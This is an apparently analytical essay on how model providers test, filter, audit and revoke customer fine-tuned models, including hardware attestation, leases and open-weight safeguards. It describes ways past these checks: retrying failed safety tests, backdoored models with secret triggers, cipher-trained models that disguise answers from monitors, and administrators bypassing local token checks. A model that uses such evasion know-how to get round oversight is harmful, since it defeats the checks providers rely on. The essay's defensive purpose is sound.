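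Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar test, which simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds, and the service stores only whether the model is deployable.

These categories cover some behaviour limits better than others. A request for help with a nerve agent would probably count as illegal advice in OpenAI's test, but no category measures whether the tuned model has become better than the base model at breaking into computers. Measuring this would require a separate skill test, run on both models.

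Neither guide gives a detection rate. The best public evidence comes from Egler and colleagues, whose eight malicious models all got past OpenAI's checks. Many of them also looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful prompts, because they had been trained to behave badly on prompts of a particular form, which a fixed test rarely uses.

The tests also block honest customers. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same dataset, settings and random seed that had produced a passing model before, but the new model failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

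Test results also depend partly on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores shifted with the random seed used in training and with the random choice of words in the replies. Suppose a provider tests a model on 100 prompts in a category and blocks it if it fails more than five. A model that fails 4 per cent of the time in the long run will be blocked in about 21 per cent of tests, and one that fails 7 per cent of the time will pass in about 29 per cent.

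An attacker can exploit this by trying again. Five independent attempts with the 7 per cent model give an 82 per cent chance of at least one pass. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run whose model fails the evaluation, which is fair to honest customers but makes retries free. The same model would pass a longer test, with 500 prompts and 25 allowed failures, only about 5 per cent of the time. The provider could also count earlier failures on the same data against each new attempt.

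### Tying the permission to the tested weights

A token can't state that a model is safe, but it can require proof that the model passed a test. For notes-v4, the testing service could sign a record like this:

```
adapter     = hash of notes-v4's weights
base        = hash of base-large's weights
test        = safety-tests-12
result      = pass
serve_in    = the hospital's live account
valid until = 2027-09-01
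signature   = ...
```

The provider would write a caveat into the hospital's token that allows deployment only with a valid record. This works like the login caveat on the contractor's token, except that the provider chooses the approving service. Before loading the adapter, the server checks the signature and date, confirms that the provider still accepts version 12 of the tests, and compares both hashes with the files it is about to run.

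The hashes prevent a customer from passing the test with one adapter and deploying another. If the record contained only the name "notes-v4", a customer able to save new weights under an old name could make that swap. The base model needs a hash too, because the test covered the adapter and base model together, and an adapter may behave differently on an updated base.

A checkpoint trained from another should inherit its restrictions, such as a ban on export, but not its test results. One more training step changes the weights and the hash, so the new checkpoint has no permission until it passes its own test.

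### False alarms on a busy service

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent that reads the training data and questions the model. It does better than a fixed test, catching 56.2 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and it audited each of the eight malicious and five harmless models 20 times.

If 20 of 10,000 jobs were attacks, roughly nine in ten of the agent's flags would fall on honest customers. If only ten were attacks, the agent would catch five or six and still flag about 100 honest customers, so 5.3 per cent of its flags would fall on actual attacks.

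For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.056 per cent, or one honest job in 1,800. The experiment was far too small to measure a rate that low. Its 1 per cent figure comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, and the true rate could plausibly be close to 5 per cent. At that rate, the provider would flag about 500 honest customers to catch the same few attacks. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, and a real service hosts a much wider variety.

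If a person spends two hours on each flag, reviewing all the flags in this example takes about 210 hours. The audits themselves are cheap. A version of the agent that could only read the data and question the models cost about $1 per audit, while the training jobs cost $120 on average. The version with every tool costs more, but probably still much less than the training.

Access to the customer's training data also helps a provider list the tasks to check for tampering. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a tuned model's answers with the base model's on a list of likely tasks. When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, the method failed to identify most of the tampered models. However, a customer could plant examples in the data to mislead the provider. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent this way, though they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed.

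### Looking for harm in the weights

A provider can also examine the adapter without prompting the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, called TRACE. The provider first trains reference models from the same base, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks. It averages the weight changes of the first group to get one reference, *C*, and combines the averages of the other two groups into another, *N*.

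For a customer's adapter, TRACE finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the adapter's change in weights:

```
customer's change ≈ a × C + b × N      (a and b at least 0)
score             = a / (a + b)
```

If the best fit for notes-v4 were *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, its score would be 0.1. The score rises with the share of the data that was harmful, though it doesn't directly estimate that share. Across four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between score and share was at least 0.986, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

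Bao and colleagues also measured how often TRACE scores a randomly chosen harmful model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. TRACE reached between 91 and 100 per cent in four settings, including one with training data unrelated to the reference models' data. It reached only 23 per cent on models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, which means it usually ranked them as safer than the harmless models. Adding reference models with secret phrases raised the figure to 72 per cent.

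TRACE needs only the weights, so it suits a provider that has promised not to read the hospital's records. It also gives the same score every time for the same adapter, unlike a test that samples replies. But the provider has to train harmful reference models for each base model it offers, and will find only the kinds of harm it included in them. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion weights, so they don't show how well TRACE works after reinforcement learning or on the largest closed models.

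### Filters the customer did not train

Some harmful models will get through any of these tests, so the provider also needs to check what its models write in daily use. It could ask the tuned model whether a request is harmful, because that model understands any code the customer taught it. But the customer may also have taught it to answer "no". *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* calls this approach untrusted monitoring, and contrasts it with trusted monitoring by a model that the customer never trained.

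A separate classifier has its own weights, which fine-tuning requests cannot change. Even if the customer removes every refusal from the hosted model, the classifier will still block the same replies.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what such filters cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. They refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones, and paid people to look for ways around each:

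| Design | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack prompts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
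| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Some of these differences need qualification. The 0.005 in the last row is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent is due to the new design, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused just 0.073 per cent. Still, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is low enough for most customers. A hospital that writes 20,000 notes a month would have about ten refused if its traffic resembled Anthropic's. The number may be higher, because hospital notes mention poisons and overdoses, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

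The design that needs the least computation uses a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside the served model into a harm score as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. The drawback for a fine-tuning service is that the customer's adapter changes them. In Anthropic's system, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the separate classifier. If a customer's training caused the probe to give harmful text a low score, the classifier would never receive that text.

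Some evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't break probes. The monitoring probe tested in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also worked on fine-tuned models that the researchers hadn't used to train it. But a customer trying to defeat the probe could reward the model for replies that the provider lets through.

A provider could avoid the problem by using the two-classifier design in the third row, which costs eight times as much as the probe design. If the original classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running a model, this design would add very roughly 7 per cent. The provider could also run the text through the base model with the adapter switched off and apply the probe there. The customer can't alter the numbers the probe would then read, but the provider has to run a second pass through the large model.

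On services where customers write the training loop, the filter should also cover samples the model generates during training, because a customer can collect them without deploying the model.

### What the filters miss

A classifier checks only for the harms it was built to detect. Anthropic's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would pass a discharge note with the wrong dose or another patient's details. Each of the hospital's other limits needs its own check. Some checks are easy to write. For example, the server could reject any note containing a patient number that isn't in the record supplied with the request. That rule is exact, but it wouldn't catch another patient's name or address.

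Filters can also miss content that the model has disguised. The older classifiers judged each reply without its prompt, and attackers found ways to make a harmful reply look innocent on its own. Judging the prompt and reply together roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses.

Disguised answers are a bigger problem with fine-tuned models. When attackers use prompts alone to make an ordinary model disguise its answers, the answers usually get worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods on a set of hard science questions, and accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. A customer who can fine-tune the model can train it to disguise its answers, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that models trained this way lose only a moderate amount of ability. A good reason to use an auditing agent as well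 as a filter is that the agent has read the training data that would explain the disguise, while the filter has not.

A filter also can't enforce a limit on a customer who controls its settings. Microsoft checks prompts and replies on its platform against default safety policies, and says all of these policies are configurable. This flexibility helps customers such as a hospital whose notes discuss self-harm. But a provider using filters against dishonest customers has to stop them from changing some settings, as Microsoft does with its test thresholds.

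### Switching off a model in use

The server must load the notes-v4 adapter to handle any request to the model, so the provider can stop the model by withdrawing one permission. The provider should then use its checkpoint records to find every model trained from notes-v4 and test or suspend those too. Servers that keep adapters in memory need to check regularly for withdrawn permissions, for the same reason they check for revoked tokens.

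Deciding whether to switch off a model is harder than switching it off. If the provider switches off notes-v4 because of a false alarm, doctors have to write their notes by hand. The provider could return the hospital to notes-v3, which passed its own test, while someone investigates. This disrupts an honest customer little and still takes the suspect model away from a dishonest one.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues for longer than a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but it also lets a dishonest one keep trying during that period. Other checks may still stop individual replies.

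OpenAI can also block a single end user instead of the whole organisation, if the customer's software attaches an identifier for that user to each request. The identifier is optional, and the customer chooses it. A hospital can use it to protect itself from one reckless employee, but a dishonest customer could invent a new identifier for every request. Only the block on the whole organisation relies on information the provider can check.

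Withdrawing permission stops future answers. It doesn't recall the notes or instructions that the model has already written.

### Who may read the prompts?

The provider's machines have to process patients' records to filter the hospital's traffic, but they don't have to keep them. A classifier can score a prompt and its reply in memory, then discard both. Many business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor replies.

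Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of someone sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, including customers who previously had zero retention. Staff may read a conversation only if the system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The review tools prevent copying, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each time they open a conversation.

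OpenAI took a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's existing checks for these customers evaluate one interaction at a time, and previews Private Safety Processing, a system that evaluates several together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI says customers have to set up storage that they control.

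Anthropic has since moved in the same direction by letting enterprise customers keep prompts and replies on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the public beta of the system behind this, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which checks for misuse without retaining customers' data.

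A customer who stores the records may be able to delete or change them. To detect this, the provider could keep a hash of each record on its own server. An altered record wouldn't match its hash, and if the customer didn't produce a record, the provider would know it was missing but couldn't recover the text. The provider could also keep the filter's scores without the text, so it could still notice 300 borderline requests from one account in an hour.

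None of this satisfies a customer that doesn't want its data on someone else's machines. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers gets that control, and no provider can test, filter or switch off what the hospital trains there.

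## What holds when the customer runs the hardware or has the weights?

A capability token limits a customer only because the provider's server refuses requests that break the token's caveats. At level 4, the customer runs the machine and can decide which requests it refuses. Special hardware can return some of that control to the provider. Once a model's weights are public, the provider has only the limits it built into the model before release.

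### A token checked on the customer's machine

Suppose the hospital's lawyers won't let patient records leave the building. The provider therefore gives the hospital a copy of base-large and a copy of the program that checks tokens. The hospital's token still caps adapters at rank 16, but an administrator there has several ways round it:

- delete the rank check from the program
- ignore the program and load the weights into ordinary training software
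- set the computer's clock back so that an expired token looks valid
- restore yesterday's copy of the budget counter after spending the budget
- if the token is a macaroon, read the root secret *K* out of the checking program and create a new token with no caveats

Public-key signatures would prevent only the last of these. The others leave every signature valid, because a signature proves what the provider allowed but can't make a machine act on it. Anderson's 1972 study required that users be unable to tamper with the mechanism that checks them, but here the user owns that mechanism.

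Encryption alone doesn't protect the weights. The processor has to decrypt them to compute anything, so the key and the decrypted weights are both in the memory of a machine the hospital controls, where an administrator can copy them.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

The one technical way round this is a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that keeps a program's memory encrypted and blocks access to it even by the machine's own operating system and administrators. Through remote attestation, the processor can also sign a report stating which program it has loaded. The provider can then keep back the key to the weights until it sees a report that names the right program. For the hospital, the process would go like this:

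1. The provider writes a training program that checks tokens, runs jobs and never writes out unencrypted weights. It computes a hash of the program, called its measurement, and puts this on a list of approved versions.
2. It encrypts base-large with a key *W* and sends the hospital the program and the encrypted file.
3. The hospital starts the program in the protected mode. The processor measures the program as it loads.
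4. The program creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves protected memory.
5. The provider's key server sends a random number, and the processor signs a report:

```
report = Sign(chip's key, measurement, firmware version,
              random number, hash of program's public key)
```

6. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the one it just sent, that the measurement is on the approved list, and that the firmware has no known holes.
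7. If everything is in order, the server encrypts *W* with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program holding the private key can decrypt it.
8. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting training jobs.

If an engineer deletes the rank check, the program's measurement changes, so the key server won't send *W*. The random number stops the hospital from replaying an old report. The public key in the report stops the hospital from running the approved program on one machine and using its genuine report to have the server encrypt *W* for a different machine.

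From then on, the protected program does the job of the provider's server. It contains the provider's public key, so it can check tokens without being able to issue them. When the contractor submits a job on notes-v3, the program reads the rank and the inherited limits from the checkpoint's record, trains, and encrypts the new checkpoint before saving it to the hospital's disk. The policy must be part of the measured program or carry the provider's signature. If the program read its maximum rank from an ordinary settings file, the hospital could change the limit without changing the measurement.

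The arrangement protects the hospital too. If the provider publishes the program's source code, the hospital can build it, confirm the measurement, and check that nothing in it sends patient records out of the building.

### How much attestation establishes

Attestation shows which program the processor loaded, but that program may still have bugs, and a program that trains large language models is far too big for anyone to analyse completely. If a malformed training file makes it run the hospital's own code, the hospital can read the weights while the attestation report still shows an approved version. The provider can reduce this risk by putting the code that handles keys and exports in a small, separate program.

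The hardware protection has to cover the whole training job. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights, which take up about 1.2 terabytes at two bytes each, so training has to spread them over many processors. Each processor needs its own attestation, and the links between processors need encryption, or an administrator could read the weights as they pass between them.

The most serious weakness is physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with such access can defeat the attestation of current processors, and the manufacturers replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. That reply is reasonable for most buyers of this hardware, who rent computers in someone else's guarded data centre, but it doesn't help a provider whose customer keeps the machine on its own premises. After one successful attack, the customer can copy the weights, and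 the provider can't take them back.

Attested hardware therefore protects well against the contractor who logs in remotely or a thief who steals a backup disk, but much less well against the hospital itself. The provider could insist that an independent data centre house the machine. The hospital could not then open the case, but it would have to give up the arrangement its lawyers wanted.

Limits on behaviour are as uncertain as they were on the provider's server. The protected program can run safety tests on a new checkpoint and filter its replies, and the hospital can't switch these off or read the test prompts. But the provider no longer sees the traffic, so it can't notice an unfamiliar kind of misuse and write a filter for it. A customer could also keep training and testing adapters until one passed, and the provider wouldn't know unless the program counted the failures and reported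 them.

### Policies that go out of date

Suppose the provider finds a serious bug in version 12 of the training program and removes that version from the approved list. The hospital's machine received *W* last month and is still running version 12. If the machine is connected to the internet, the program can check with the key server each hour whether it may continue. But the hospital can unplug the cable, and some customers, such as military ones, run networks that are never connected to the internet.

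If the customer can block an order to stop, the provider has to issue permission to continue instead, usually as a lease that expires. A program that renews a 30-day lease whenever it has a connection can keep working through an outage of up to 30 days. But a customer who hears that the provider is about to revoke access can also disconnect the machine and keep using the model for up to 30 days. The lease length sets both the longest outage a customer can survive and the longest delay before a revocation takes effect, so the provider can't improve one without making the other worse. On a network with no outside connection, someone has to carry in each renewal on a disk.

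Enforcing a lease or a budget requires a clock or counter that the hospital can't turn back. An administrator can change the computer's clock, so the program needs a protected clock or a signed time from outside. To get around a budget, the contractor could use 16 million of 20 million text tokens, restore the disk from a backup made the day before, and have the full 20 million again. Encrypting the counter doesn't prevent this, since the old encrypted copy is genuine. The program has to compare its saved state with a hardware counter that can only go up.

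### The customer's objection

A lease lets the provider stop a hospital's model remotely. The provider might do this only in response to misuse, but the hospital also has to plan for a shutdown during a price dispute or on a government's orders. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how seriously a customer may take this risk, even when the supplier has no way to shut the model down remotely.

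The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor recorded risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either rule.

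The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from supplying certain sensitive systems. An internal memo argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could reach a deployed model, and held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

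A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system as well as those who might sabotage it. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the court found the Secretary of War had acted within his authority because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, the majority held that the law requires no bad motive and that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA quotes the dissenting judge,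 Karen Henderson, who warned that on this reading a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

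The customer's worry is well founded, whatever the full court decides. Anthropic couldn't change the copy the Pentagon was running, but a Claude model can't be patched like ordinary software, so each improvement comes as a whole new model that Anthropic has trained. The Pentagon and its cloud companies test every new model before approving it, which reduces the risk but has the same limits as any behaviour test. A supplier with a key server would have far more direct power than Anthropic had. The Pentagon objected even to a contract it could have broken, so it would be very unlikely to accept a lease that expires.

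A provider can partly answer the objection by giving up some control. It could fix the policy for the length of the contract, issue leases long enough for the customer to switch suppliers, and let the customer choose when to install a new version. An independent body could control renewals, with both sides agreeing in advance on the grounds for refusal. Each concession would also help a dishonest customer keep a misused model running longer. A hospital that depends on the model for discharge notes could probably accept a 30-day lease, but an army may refuse any lease, in which case the provider has to rely on the contract or decline the sale.

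### What a provider can build into released weights

Once anyone can download a model, the provider can't cut off access by withholding a key. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily disable any filter shipped alongside the weights, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open models to remove their safeguards. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update of GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

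Refusals are a poor safeguard here, because a little fine-tuning removes them and leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A provider can instead try to keep the model from learning that material by filtering it out of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses trillions of words of text.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text, over ten times more than earlier defences applied after pretraining had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

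That is far more than the five steps that undid Llama-2's refusals, and 15 times the hospital contractor's whole budget. So filtering could help a provider that never releases its weights, because a cap on training might stop a customer from teaching the filtered model a whole field of science. The cap would need testing on each model, because larger models learn more from each example and nobody yet knows whether they need more thorough filtering.

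Filtering has gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and they conclude from the work so far that filtering can keep out knowledge of an entire scientific field but does little for simpler tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

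Thinking Machines suggests why biology may be easier. Much of the field's dangerous knowledge consists of experimental results, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. The company accepts that a capable enough model might still work out some of what the filter removed, and models have become much better at science since these experiments.

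### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

The provider can also try to make the finished weights hard to change in harmful ways. In tamper-resistant training, it simulates an attacker during its own training. At each round, it takes a copy of the current weights *w*, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a few steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts *w* to reduce

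```
loss = ordinary loss(w) + λ × harm(w after simulated attack)
```

The first term of the training objective keeps the model useful, and the second is meant to find starting weights from which the attack fails. This protection is part of the weights, so it remains when the customer has them, whereas a penalty added during a customer's job works only while the provider runs that job.

Tamper-resistant training covers only the attacks the provider thought to simulate. A real attacker can use a different step size, other data or many more steps, and with the weights on their own computer they can try as often as they like with no one tracking their attempts. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 of Tinker credits for work on this and other problems, and names resistance to attack strategies left out of training as a key test of success. Casper and colleagues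 write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so a developer can at most hope to make the work onerous.

A developer that accepts this has to ask what its model could do with no safeguards left. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with the refusals trained away and found that it gave no new help with weapons or hacking. Because this result didn't depend on the refusals surviving, it is better evidence for a release decision than any refusal rate. FAR.AI, one of four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release, also looked for dangerous abilities in those areas and found none that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models.

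But "no new help" means no more help than other open-weight models already gave. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already released, small increases could each pass and still add up to a large one, just as each of a customer's fine-tuning jobs can look harmless compared with the one before. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed point, such as what a person can do with a search engine and no AI. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

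### Is hosted fine-tuning much safer than open weights?

Stanford HAI's 2024 policy brief argues that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to an open model's. It advises governments to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public. Thinking Machines considers the risk lower because the provider can still monitor customers and cut off their access.

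The Stanford researchers are right that refusals are easy to remove, and they found that removing them was as easy and cheap on the closed model as on the open one.

Thinking Machines is right that a hosted service can still enforce limits after a customer has removed the model's refusals. Every request still goes through the provider, which can run a separate filter that the customer never trained.

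Monitoring helps more when the harm takes more requests. Suppose the provider has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each harmful request, independently of the others, and closes the account when it does. Someone who needs a single answer gets it undetected 99 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than releasing the weights, where nobody would monitor requests at all. Someone running a hacking campaign that takes 300 requests would finish undetected only about 5 per cent of the time.

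The advantage also exists only if the provider uses its powers, including on the samples that customers take during training. If a customer can export the adapter and download the base model, as customers can with most models on Tinker, the provider can revoke access only on its own machines. The case for hosting as a safer middle stage is therefore strongest for a closed model whose checkpoints never leave the server.
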